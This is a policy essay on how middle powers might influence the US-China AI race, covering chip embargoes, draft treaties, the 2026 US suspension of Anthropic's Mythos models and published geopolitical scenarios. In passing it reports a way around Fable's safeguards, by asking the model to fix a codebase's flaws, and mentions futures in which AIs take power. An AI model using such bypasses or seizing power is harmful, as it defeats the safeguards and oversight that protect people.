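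Middle powers can't afford to compete in this race and have few ways to stop it. The paper accepts that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay AI programmes by refusing to supply them, but predicts that the superpowers would build their own supply chains in "a handful of years". A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but nobody could say exactly which AI experiment would justify a nuclear strike, and there is no milder version of the threat to try first.

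That leaves what the paper calls the Vassal's Wager, in which a middle power allies itself with one superpower and hopes it wins the race. The wager succeeds only if the superpower wins, keeps control of its AI, avoids a devastating war, and then respects the sovereignty of an ally that can no longer resist it. If the chances of these are 70%, 80%, 80% and 70% (illustrative numbers that don't come from the paper), the wager succeeds 31% of the time.

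A low number doesn't prove that the wager is a mistake, because a neutral country also faces war and loss of control. If the other superpower would never respect its enemy's ally after winning, then on the same numbers neutrality is as good as the wager when either winner would have a 49% chance (70% × 70%) of respecting a neutral country. A policy that makes the race less likely is better than both, because it reduces the dangers that the ally and the neutral country share.

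Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) is more hopeful about what countries can negotiate. It calls the UAE "a valued partner, not a vassal state", because the UAE traded its money, energy and geopolitical position for American models and infrastructure. That fairly describes the bargain so far, but the wager concerns a time when the United States no longer needs Emirati money. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* proposes that middle powers prepare for that time by ensuring that any superintelligence refuses to crush them. They would have to secure this while they still had something to offer.

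### Which assumptions produce the result

The lack of cooperation is an assumption of the model, so the model can't show that cooperation would fail. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theory paper, finds that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a superpower's own interest if the harm to it from an uncontrolled system would outweigh what it expects to gain from supremacy. On that view, a third country could change the outcome by producing convincing evidence of the danger, even if it couldn't coerce anyone.

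Much also depends on whether the leader's advantage keeps growing. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* acknowledges that if progress levels off before AI can automate research, no single factor decides the outcome and prediction gets harder. Middle powers could still lose much of their influence, because American or Chinese companies might automate large parts of their economies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* questions whether sovereign AI is a "pipe dream" for them, partly because advanced models might help to build the next ones.

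The model also depends on AI superiority overcoming every defence. If James Fearon is right that even a country with AGI couldn't safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear state, Britain, France and India could refuse some of a winner's demands. Forethought advises middle powers with nuclear weapons to make sure they could retaliate after a first strike. That ability would make permanent domination less likely, but it wouldn't help against an AI that nobody controlled.

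The paper is least convincing on supply chains. A delay of a handful of years is long in a race that the paper expects to move fast. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence follows AGI by five months. If Taiwan and the Netherlands could hold up a programme for even two years, governments would have time to negotiate. But an embargo stops only the supply of new chips. Once AI can do its own research, the leader might reach superintelligence with the chips it already has. Supplier countries therefore have most of their influence before AI research is automated, when fewer people are alarmed enough to use that influence.

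### What a Dutch embargo would do

Several of the most important chokepoints are in third countries.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Closest alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography | ASML in the Netherlands, with mirrors from Zeiss in Germany | None on the market |
| Making leading-edge chips | TSMC in Taiwan | Samsung in South Korea, Intel in the United States |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea | Micron in the United States |
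| Coating equipment and light-sensitive materials for EUV | Tokyo Electron and several materials companies in Japan | Few |

Each of ASML's EUV machines costs roughly €200 million, and the company sold 44 in 2024. The buyers are a few manufacturers, chiefly TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel and Micron. Nvidia and Google don't buy the machines but depend on manufacturers that do. China has never received an EUV machine. Its leading chipmaker, SMIC, makes Huawei's AI chips with older ASML machines that use deep-ultraviolet light and need spare parts and servicing.

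If the Dutch government stopped all exports of new EUV machines, the effect on the supply of AI chips might take a year to appear. Machines that had already arrived would still take months to install and test, and an advanced chip spends about three months or more in the factory.

A rough calculation shows what could happen after that. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If this year's sales are counted as 1 and earlier sales grew at the same rate, the world will have a total of about 1.7 at the end of the year. Without an embargo, the total grows to 4.2, 10.4 and 26 over the next three years. If an embargo holds annual sales at 2.5 in those years, the total is still 4.2 after the first year, but it reaches only 6.7 after the second and 9.2 after the third, about 35% of what it would otherwise have been.

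This probably overstates the effect, because designers would keep improving their chips and factories could shift some production from phone processors to AI chips. A ban on spare parts and servicing would work much faster, because EUV machines need regular maintenance by specialists. Output would probably start to fall within months.

Replacing ASML would take years. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine that produced EUV light but hadn't yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The United States has no company that builds complete EUV machines, though ASML makes their light sources in San Diego. If the Dutch imposed an embargo, Washington could respond by withholding those light sources, and then nobody would get new machines.

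American law also limits what the Dutch government can allow. Washington claims authority over some goods made abroad with American technology (the foreign direct product rule) and over foreign goods with more than a certain share of controlled American content, normally 25% (the *de minimis* rule). In October 2023 it lowered this threshold to zero for certain lithography machines going to advanced Chinese factories, unless the exporting country controlled the machines itself. The Dutch put two of the affected models on their own control list in September 2024, and ASML then applied for its licences in The Hague instead of Washington. The Dutch had regained the decision, but by adopting a policy close to the American one.

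These rules make it hard for the Dutch to sell to China against American wishes, but don't oblige them to sell to anyone. The obstacles to an embargo on America's suppliers are political. The Netherlands depends on American military protection, and the embargo would first hurt companies in Taiwan and South Korea, countries whose help the Dutch would need. The Dutch also couldn't cut off only American companies, because TSMC decides whose chips it makes.

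In *Europe 2031*, the Dutch give way to Washington in 2028 over older machines in China. This is believable because the real Dutch government had already yielded several times. It let ASML's licence to export an EUV machine to China lapse in 2019, and in 2023 it began to restrict the more advanced of the older machines. But in all these cases, real and fictional, Washington wanted the Dutch to cut off China, so they are weaker evidence about a Dutch refusal to supply American chipmakers, which has never happened. The scenario also has Washington demanding control of ASML in 2031, which suggests the company is still hard to replace.

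### Factories, shared projects and votes

ASML's power comes from a single product, but AI also needs many ordinary ones. According to *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, companies that invent general-purpose technologies often keep only a small fraction of the benefits, and competition between AI developers could push prices down. Most of the factories and other assets that AI would make more productive are outside the United States. Middle powers should therefore get much of the economic gain if they can keep buying access to the best models. The essay recommends that they build robots, batteries and semiconductors rather than try to catch up with American models.

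A factory full of robots gives its owner little influence if a foreign supplier can switch off the software. Governments already know how much depends on that access. Crawford and colleagues report that after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, Canada, Japan and the European Union were among those that asked for it so that they could defend themselves against attacks.

A shared frontier model would reduce that risk. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries pool their computing power and talent. Leicht's *The Moonshot* sketches a joint project for middle powers, which readers can take either as a plan or as proof that the idea is absurd. Leicht argues that these countries' capital markets are too shallow to fund the project privately and that no single government could afford it. Liu (2026), in *Away from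 the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, prefers small groups of countries with complementary strengths. Such a group would be cheaper, and one that included the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could do some good without training a frontier model.

Hosting data centres also gives countries some influence, as the Gulf states have found. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, think democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. If Washington accepts that, countries with spare land and electricity can ask for something in return for hosting. Refusing to host would hurt the United States less than refusing to supply lithography machines, because it could build data centres at home, though more slowly.

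Countries can use votes in international bodies to put a treaty on the agenda, though those votes can't shut down a data centre. Ireland began proposing UN resolutions against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and the General Assembly adopted one unanimously in 1961. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature seven years later. Ireland didn't force the superpowers into the treaty, which suited them both, but it did start the discussion. No third country does this in *AI 2040*.

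### Third countries in the treaty drafts

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty to delay superintelligence, possibly for decades. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published it in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. They could later admit states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development", which presumably means countries like the Netherlands and Taiwan.

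The draft gives a good reason to take other countries seriously. If America paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If America and China both paused but didn't enforce the limits elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues would therefore offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure, and use sanctions to pressure reluctant ones. They keep the council small so it can change the rules quickly. In a separate post, MIRI argues that the agreement could work without every country, as long as its members control advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access. America and China can't control all of these without Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

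The limits would be intrusive for a country outside the council. Waslekar's comparison implies that India's language models used about 10<sup>23</sup> operations in 2025, ten times the level at which monitoring begins. Indian developers would therefore need permission from a body run by the US and China for models that threaten nobody. India would have good reason to ask for a seat on the council before signing.

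*AI 2040* suggests that third countries could host the superpowers' data centres. It warns that if its proposed deal between the United States and China collapsed after several years, both sides would resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. It therefore recommends that each side be able to destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal. One method is a remote kill switch. The other, summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, is to put American data centres in Mongolia, beside China, and Chinese ones in Canada, beside the United States. Each government could then destroy its rival's data centres without attacking its rival's territory, which should make a world war less likely.

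In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that this treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, when their governments would bargain over security guarantees, exemptions and access to technology. He also thinks such exposed sites could tempt someone to strike first in a crisis. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi quotes Kyle Corbitt, who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres on the grounds that their country is a soft target. Zvi replies that getting Canada to agree wouldn't be an especially hard part of the plan if the economics worked out.

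Host countries might face serious risks. Friedman cites the scenario's own estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. A host government would have to plan for strikes, even though not every such failure would lead to them. People who work in and around the sites might not agree that destroying the sites would be bloodless. But neither superpower could carry out this part of the plan without a host's consent, so Canada and Mongolia could demand a say in the deal itself.

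Other countries might help settle disputes, because the deal has no method for doing so. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes this its main objection. The plan explains in detail how each side could cripple the other's computing power, but when they disagree about which research is safe, their presidents threaten each other until one gives in. Governments usually sign agreements to limit that kind of bargaining, as members of the World Trade Organization did when they accepted its procedure for disputes. The critic suspects that the gap is deliberate. Any procedure that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither is likely to let other countries cast the deciding vote.

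One of the scenario's authors at the AI Futures Project replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better mechanism. The author argued that open research and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present even if governments had to improvise case by case. The critic answered that the lack of structure could stop leaders from signing, because they would be accepting a definite threat to their economies to avoid a vaguer one.

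Using third countries as tiebreakers has some historical precedent. In 1981, after Algeria mediated a settlement to the hostage crisis, Iran and the United States set up a tribunal in The Hague. Each side chose three members, and three more came from other countries. The two governments were at least as hostile as America and China are now, yet the tribunal settled thousands of claims. But those claims were about money, and a government that believed its survival was at stake might ignore a ruling. Arbitration would therefore work best for smaller disputes, such as whether a particular training method is safe.

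### Who pays first

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a follow-up to the pessimistic model, describes how middle powers could start without either superpower. They would sign an agreement that takes effect only when its members have at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The members would then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders, and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider continued dangerous research, all the members would impose the same penalties, starting with tighter controls and escalating to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence, though invoking it against a nuclear power would be frightening.

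The EU and India could reach the threshold for starting the coalition on their own, since together they have about 21% of world GDP at market exchange rates and 23% of the population. As the coalition grew, each superpower could badly damage the other by joining it, and the proposal's proponents hope that this would eventually turn the race into cooperation.

The threshold also addresses a collective action problem. Suppose each of 20 countries values preventing a disastrous race at 100 and loses 5 by joining, and each member raises the chance of success by two percentage points. A country's own membership is then worth only 2 to it, so it stays out and hopes the others will act. If all 20 joined, each would gain 40 and lose 5. If the agreement takes effect only when all 20 have signed, every signature is decisive, and no country takes the loss before the others have committed. Once a coalition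 has more members than it needs, each is tempted to leave, so the proposal makes trade harder for outsiders.

In practice, the losses would be much less equal. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would give up export income and risk losing American protection, while a country that makes no AI hardware would lose little by signing. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November 2026, didn't have to divide such losses because it set no common risk limits, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). A serious coalition would need the supplier countries from the start, and its other members would have to compensate them. It would also have to act early, because a superpower that thought total victory was near might put up with almost any embargo.

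Washington could meanwhile make separate offers to the coalition members it most needed. *Europe 2031* shows how little it might have to offer, since the Dutch vote against retaliation once Washington exempts them from rationing. To keep the Netherlands, home of ASML, on its side, a coalition would have to offer the Dutch something they valued more than unlimited access to the best AI during a shortage.

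## How the two-country scenarios compare with events since 2025

No country has tried an embargo on American chipmakers, but events have begun to test other assumptions in the two-country scenarios. The four most important are that China would pool its AI companies, that the United States' partners would follow its lead, that the two countries would settle any limits on AI between themselves, and that other countries would change nothing by acting on their own. No scenario states all four explicitly, and each could be right or wrong however fast AI advances.

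### Beijing and its AI companies

In *AI 2027*, China's leader overcomes his suspicion of software companies in mid-2026 and starts to nationalise AI research. The companies have to share information immediately, and over the next year their best researchers move into a single collective led by DeepCent. The collective gets a huge new data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant and can use almost half of China's AI computing power. By the end of 2026 its members share model weights and divide up work between their data centres.

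The real event closest to these scenarios is the Chinese state's investment in DeepSeek. The company raised over 50 billion yuan in June 2026, and *China's DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that investors had to put their money into a partnership managed by Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) concludes that the deal strengthened Liang's control. *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* (The Information) describes a round of nearly $16 billion that included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions and leading technology investors. The state therefore owns part of DeepSeek, but Liang still seems to run it.

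Other companies have more room to refuse than they would under nationalisation. Graylin and colleagues report that central and local governments are both seeking shares in start-ups, and that companies that plan to do business abroad often resist because state ownership could put off foreign customers. They also find that Chinese developers still train their frontier models largely on recent Nvidia chips, which they access through partners outside China. Beijing therefore couldn't gather those chips at a Chinese power plant.

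Chinese companies also continued to publish model weights, although Alibaba kept some of its models closed. Laboratory leaders told Graylin that this was a business decision. In October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through a website, app or programming interface. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* adds that until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

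Under such rules, Beijing could delay or block the release of a powerful open model, which would matter a great deal to countries that rely on Chinese weights. But restricting exports is different from merging China's AI companies, and there is no public sign of the merger that *AI 2027* describes. Companies could share information secretly, but if half of China's AI computing power moved to one project, its other users would almost certainly notice. The scenario doesn't complete the merger until 2027, so it could still be right that China will centralize AI development, even if the date is wrong.

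### Eighteen days without Mythos

In 2026 the American government intervened in Anthropic more abruptly than the Chinese government is known to have intervened in any leading AI company. Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In April the company gave the first version only to selected partners. Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In early June, Anthropic offered the European Union access, and India would reportedly get it too. The company also released Fable 5, a related model with stronger safeguards, to the public.

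On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check the nationality of every user, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws without a workaround.

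| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic disables Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users |
| 26 June | Selected American companies and agencies regain Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public worldwide |
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1 for approved partners |
| 10 September | News outlets report that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has Mythos 5 |

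Sources disagree on some details. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* dates the partial return of Mythos 5 to 30 June, but Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations* (2026) had reported it three days earlier. It is unclear whether ENISA lost a model it was already using or one it was about to receive, and The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) gives both versions. The cut-off was not quite total. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, found that some early testers, including Cisco, had kept the preview version. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout.

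In Anthropic's own scenario *2028*, published a month before the June order, allies help the United States keep advanced AI from China and grow closer to the United States as a result. The order treated those allies the same as other foreigners. Even in *AI 2027*, the White House gives its closest allies some access.

The order angered allied politicians. A European Commission spokesman said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Canada's Mark Carney said that having only one option was never a good idea. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal, a French centrist, and Geert Wilders, of the Dutch far right, made similar demands for independence. Outlook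 Business reports that the order revived an argument in India about whether to build frontier models or concentrate on applications.

France did more than complain. *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026) reports that four days after the order, the French prime minister announced that the country would adopt a model based on Mistral's technology and that its domestic intelligence agency would replace the American software company Palantir with a French one. The order may not have caused either decision, since governments usually take longer than four days to choose an intelligence supplier, and the EU had already launched its own programme to reduce dependence on foreign technology.

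None of these governments retaliated, for example by restricting supplies to American chipmakers. Anton Leicht, an AI expert at the Carnegie Endowment, said in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) that Chinese open models would be an attractive backup for some uses. But he thought no country, including China, was close enough to America in data centres or chips to make the US government reconsider.

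The German Marshall Fund argues that export controls on frontier AI can't work without countries such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. That is true of chips, but Washington only had to write to one American company to cut off a model.

Washington also seems to have ended the dispute without making concessions to its allies. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the controls were lifted because Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for releasing its models and report malicious use. He kept the right to reimpose them. More than 100 American and allied security experts had called for the controls to be removed, and Anthropic's chief executive had met President Trump at the G7 summit in France. Either may have helped, but there is no good evidence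 that foreign governments' protests did.

Access remained uneven after the controls ended. ENISA received Mythos 5 more than a week after Anthropic had launched its successor. Britain's institute, which had tested earlier models before release, didn't get Mythos 5.1 in advance, although comparable American organisations did. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that British officials feared a wider turn to protectionism and that Anthropic hadn't explained its decision. The institute had regained early access by December, when its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported on tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

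In *Europe 2031*, America restricts European access to its best models in 2029. The real order came two days after the scenario's release, as Schaefer (2026) points out in *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive*. In the scenario, a shortage of computing power leads Washington to impose a lasting quota, while the real order concerned security and lasted 18 days. Still, the order showed that an American official could cut off Europe's access at a few hours' notice.

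The assumption that Washington's partners would follow it is therefore half right. They couldn't restore their access and didn't try to punish the United States for removing it. But they were less willing to accept American leadership than the allies in *2028* are, and some now have a stronger reason to pay for a second supplier. *AI 2027*, in which the allies are furious but can do little, is closer to what happened.

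### Who is negotiating limits

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, though they haven't designed a treaty like the one in *AI 2040*. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

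Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* reports that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account said AI should always remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

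A channel for incidents is modest, but it fits what Graylin heard in Shanghai in July. Participants there cited the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies accepted rules to prevent dangerous encounters while remaining rivals. Graylin thought Beijing would be more receptive to joint work against criminals and terrorists than to proposals about losing control of AI. His contacts were willing to cooperate but doubted the United States would keep its promises. A treaty like the one in *AI 2040*, which depends on a shared fear of losing control, would need much more than the two governments have announced.

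Other countries haven't waited for the United States and China. In July, in Geneva, the United Nations held its first meeting devoted to AI governance, which was open to all members. Most non-governmental groups that sent in proposals ranked safety first, while governments prioritized acquiring skills and technology. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*).

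The United States and China didn't sign the Paris Call, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did. Governments without frontier developers can therefore get promises from American companies without going through Washington. But Google and Meta didn't sign, and the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Guterres can propose a framework but can't make either country accept it.

No countries, including the United States and China, have yet made an international agreement that would stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model. The strongest restraints have come from single jurisdictions. The US government recalled two models in June, and since August the European Commission has had the power to restrict models' access to the EU market. *AI 2040* may still be right that a serious treaty would have to start with the United States and China, but the 2026 talks are too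 vague to show that it is.

### Britain's request and Iran's missiles

Britain, a third country, tried to change an American decision and failed. After the June order, Keir Starmer's government lobbied the White House for an exemption. Several reports say the request had "zero chance", but City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* traces those words to one unnamed source in the *Telegraph*, so they may not be an official answer. Britain got no exemption, and the controls ended for every country at the same time.

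Britain had a better claim to special treatment than most countries. Its institute had helped Anthropic and the US government test Fable's safeguards before the model's release, and Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners. Washington still treated it the same as countries that had contributed nothing.

The EU's case is harder to judge because ENISA eventually got the model. *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that Brussels had been negotiating for it. But Anthropic had been willing to provide it in early June, before the American order intervened. The negotiations may have brought access sooner or improved its terms, or ENISA might have received the model without them.

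Iran changed an outcome much more clearly. Its attacks in March 2026 damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf and led the United Arab Emirates to redesign its planned AI campus. The decision to attack was Iran's, not Washington's or Beijing's. This disproves the strongest version of the claim, that third countries have no effect of their own. It doesn't disprove a weaker version, because the attacks affected where companies could safely put computing power, not which country had the best models.

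Britain needed Washington's permission, while Iran could reach the data centres with its own missiles. The Dutch are between the two, because they can withhold lithography machines without anyone's permission but can't trade them for an American model unless Washington agrees.

### Why the record is still inconclusive

Most of the important events in the scenarios, including the main diplomatic crisis in *AI 2027*, are set at dates that haven't arrived yet. If middle powers lose their influence once AI does most AI research, a third country that mattered a great deal in 2026 might not matter later. A country that achieved nothing in 2026 might gain influence if a frightening accident made both superpowers look for a mediator.

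A few events are also weak evidence when both views could explain them. Suppose, for illustration, that a British request for an exemption had a 90% chance of failing if the two-country story is right and a 60% chance if it is wrong. A reader who began with even odds should give the two-country story a 60% probability after the refusal. Four independent refusals with the same probabilities would raise that to about 84%. But if four governments were refused because of the same order, their refusals would be little stronger evidence than one.

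That order may also reveal more about one administration than about the balance of power. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) places it in a longer dispute in which the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The dispute can't fully explain the order, because OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. Still, a different president might have consulted Britain first or kept the controls in place for years.

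None of the countries with the strongest positions in the chip supply chain has used its position against the United States, which would be the most informative kind of event. Their restraint might mean that the threat would fail, or that 18 days of access to American models wasn't worth risking American military protection.

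## Geopolitical futures that are rarely written

Few scenarios show a supplier country using its position against the United States. Finding other missing futures requires a way to list possibilities without starting from a favourite story.

### A grid of 72 futures

Morphological analysis is one such method. Ritchey (2002), in *General Morphological Analysis*, credits the astronomer Fritz Zwicky with pioneering it. The analyst chooses the main uncertainties, gives each a few possible states and considers every combination. Ritchey (2022), in an overview also called *General Morphological Analysis*, explains how to reduce the number of combinations, which can be huge. The analyst compares the states in pairs and, if two can't coexist, discards every combination that contains both. Seven uncertainties with six states each give 279,936 combinations but only 756 pairs to check.

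Four questions cover much of the disagreement about AI and world politics:

- How many states lead: one, two, several, or none clearly?
- How do other countries get access to the best AI: openly, as a ration from a patron, or by buying from either side?
- Who controls frontier AI: companies or governments?
- How do Washington and Beijing stand: in rivalry, in agreement or at war?

These give 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 72 combinations, but three pairs of answers look inconsistent. If only one state leads, other countries can't choose between two sides when buying the best AI. If no state leads, a patron can't ration AI to its clients, because they could get the same AI elsewhere. Each of these contradictions removes six combinations. The third pair, war and company control, is implausible in practice because governments at war would almost certainly take charge of their best AI. Excluding it removes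 another ten, leaving 50.

According to Ritchey, analysts typically discard 90% or even 99% of combinations. A stricter test here could discard the unfamiliar futures that the exercise is supposed to find.

### Where the published scenarios fall

Two more sets of scenarios help fill the grid. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, RAND, 2025) describes eight futures that differ in whether one or several actors develop AGI and in who gains power from it. *The Four GEO Scenarios* (Blavatnik School of Government, University of Oxford, 2026) covers the global economic order up to 2040, with AI as one part of it.

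| States that lead | Open access | Rationed by a patron | Bought from either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | – | *Situational Awareness*; Anthropic's hopeful *2028*; RAND's "The New '90s", "Authoritarian Advantage" and "Mushroom Cloud Computing" | Inconsistent |
| Two | *AI 2040* | Both endings of *AI 2027*; *Europe 2031*; Oxford's "G vs G" | OpenAI's four scenarios; Anthropic's feared *2028*; RAND's "Cold War 2"; Oxford's "G Zero", "G2" and "GX" |
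| Several | – | RAND's "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads" | – |
| None clearly | RAND's "The Wild Frontier" | Inconsistent | – |

The placements are rough, because few of these texts cover all four questions, and in some the answers change as the story goes on. Two of RAND's futures don't fit at all. In one, a treaty holds AGI back, and in the other, the AIs take power, so neither companies nor governments control them.

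Of the 21 published futures in the table, 19 have one or two leading states. The other two are in the rows with several leaders or none, although those rows contain half of the 50 consistent combinations. Ten combinations include war between Washington and Beijing, as does one published future, "Mushroom Cloud Computing", in which China fears falling permanently behind and threatens Taiwan.

The gaps in this grid depend on the questions used to build it. An American lead and a Chinese lead share a row, which looks full even though most of its stories are about America. The grid also leaves out how a crisis begins, which hides any future that a small country sets in motion. Other analysts' choices have similar effects. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, combines AI's capability, its controllability and the number of leading developers to get 30 possibilities. It focuses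 on five, chosen partly to highlight neglected risks, but none of the three variables concerns what countries without a leading developer can do. Canada, whose government co-hosted the workshop behind the scenarios, is one of those countries.

### What middle powers do in the Oxford scenarios

The Oxford team comes closest to filling the gap. It sorts middle powers into three types and describes how each behaves in all four futures. Connectors, such as the UAE and Turkey, do business with both superpowers. Growing powers, such as India, Brazil and Nigeria, have large home markets and want more influence in international institutions. Plurilateralists, such as Canada, Japan and Australia, are rich, open economies that have traditionally sided with the United States.

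| Scenario | Washington and Beijing | Connectors | Growing powers | Plurilateralists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G Zero | America gives up economic leadership and nobody fully replaces it | The UAE courts both and opens an AI campus with DeepSeek | India and Brazil help to reshape lending and climate policy | Expand a Pacific trade pact, which the EU joins |
| G vs G | Both regularly use economic coercion | Struggle to deal with both blocs | India leads an "anti-coercion" movement | Form defensive coalitions but trust one another little |
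| G2 | They manage their rivalry and sign an AI safety agreement | Prosper by trading with both | Start a group that includes both superpowers | Regroup around America, with mutual cooperation as insurance |
| GX | A few American and Chinese technology companies dominate | Seek access from both | India builds up its own technology companies | Many accept American terms |

Dealing with both the US and China works well in the "G2" scenario but barely works in "G vs G". An Emirati planner could learn from that comparison, which *AI 2027* doesn't offer.

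It is only a partial exception, though, because the middle powers mostly adapt to an order that the superpowers or their companies created. India's movement is the main case of a middle power taking the initiative, and the scenario doesn't show whether the movement ever stops anyone from using coercion. The Blavatnik School of Government also excludes a world war and Chinese hegemony from all four futures.

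### An ally cut off by its patron

*Europe 2031* depicts Washington rationing AI to Europe. In June 2026, Washington briefly cut off every foreign user's access to two Anthropic models. But none of these works describes in detail a long suspension of AI access aimed at one close ally.

Suppose South Korea's hospitals, banks and ministries run on American AI agents and have laid off many of the people who used to do the work. Washington demands that Seoul stop selling memory chips to China. Seoul refuses and loses access to the agents. It can't return to its old procedures, so within days it has to choose between giving in and switching to a weaker open model, probably a Chinese one. It could also slow its deliveries of memory to American chip designers. Even if Seoul gives in, Japan and Germany will have seen what happened and start paying for a second supplier, so the threat gets weaker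 each time Washington carries it out.

In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variation on *AI 2027*, Washington offers to share 15% of America's AI computing power among governments that admit American inspectors. It also gives its closest allies votes on some major decisions. Over a dozen countries, including India and Brazil, refuse the offer because it would leave them dependent and they have another advanced model available.

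An early sign would be allied governments requiring public services to be able to switch to another developer's model within days. A much stronger sign would be an American suspension order naming a single ally.

### A coalition that includes neither superpower

There are many proposals for such a coalition but hardly any stories in which one succeeds or fails. RAND's coalition of democracies includes the United States and depends on its lead. Oxford's anti-coercion movement is the nearest equivalent, because its members offer one another some insurance against pressure.

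A group of countries could plausibly begin with insurance, since it provokes the superpowers less than an embargo. Suppose ten countries each rely on American AI for 10 units of work and own enough chips and open models to do 2 units themselves. If Washington cuts off one member, the others can lend it their capacity, and the pool of 20 units easily covers the 10 it lost. If this worked, the members might then buy chips together, later train a shared model, and finally use their position in the supply chain to bargain.

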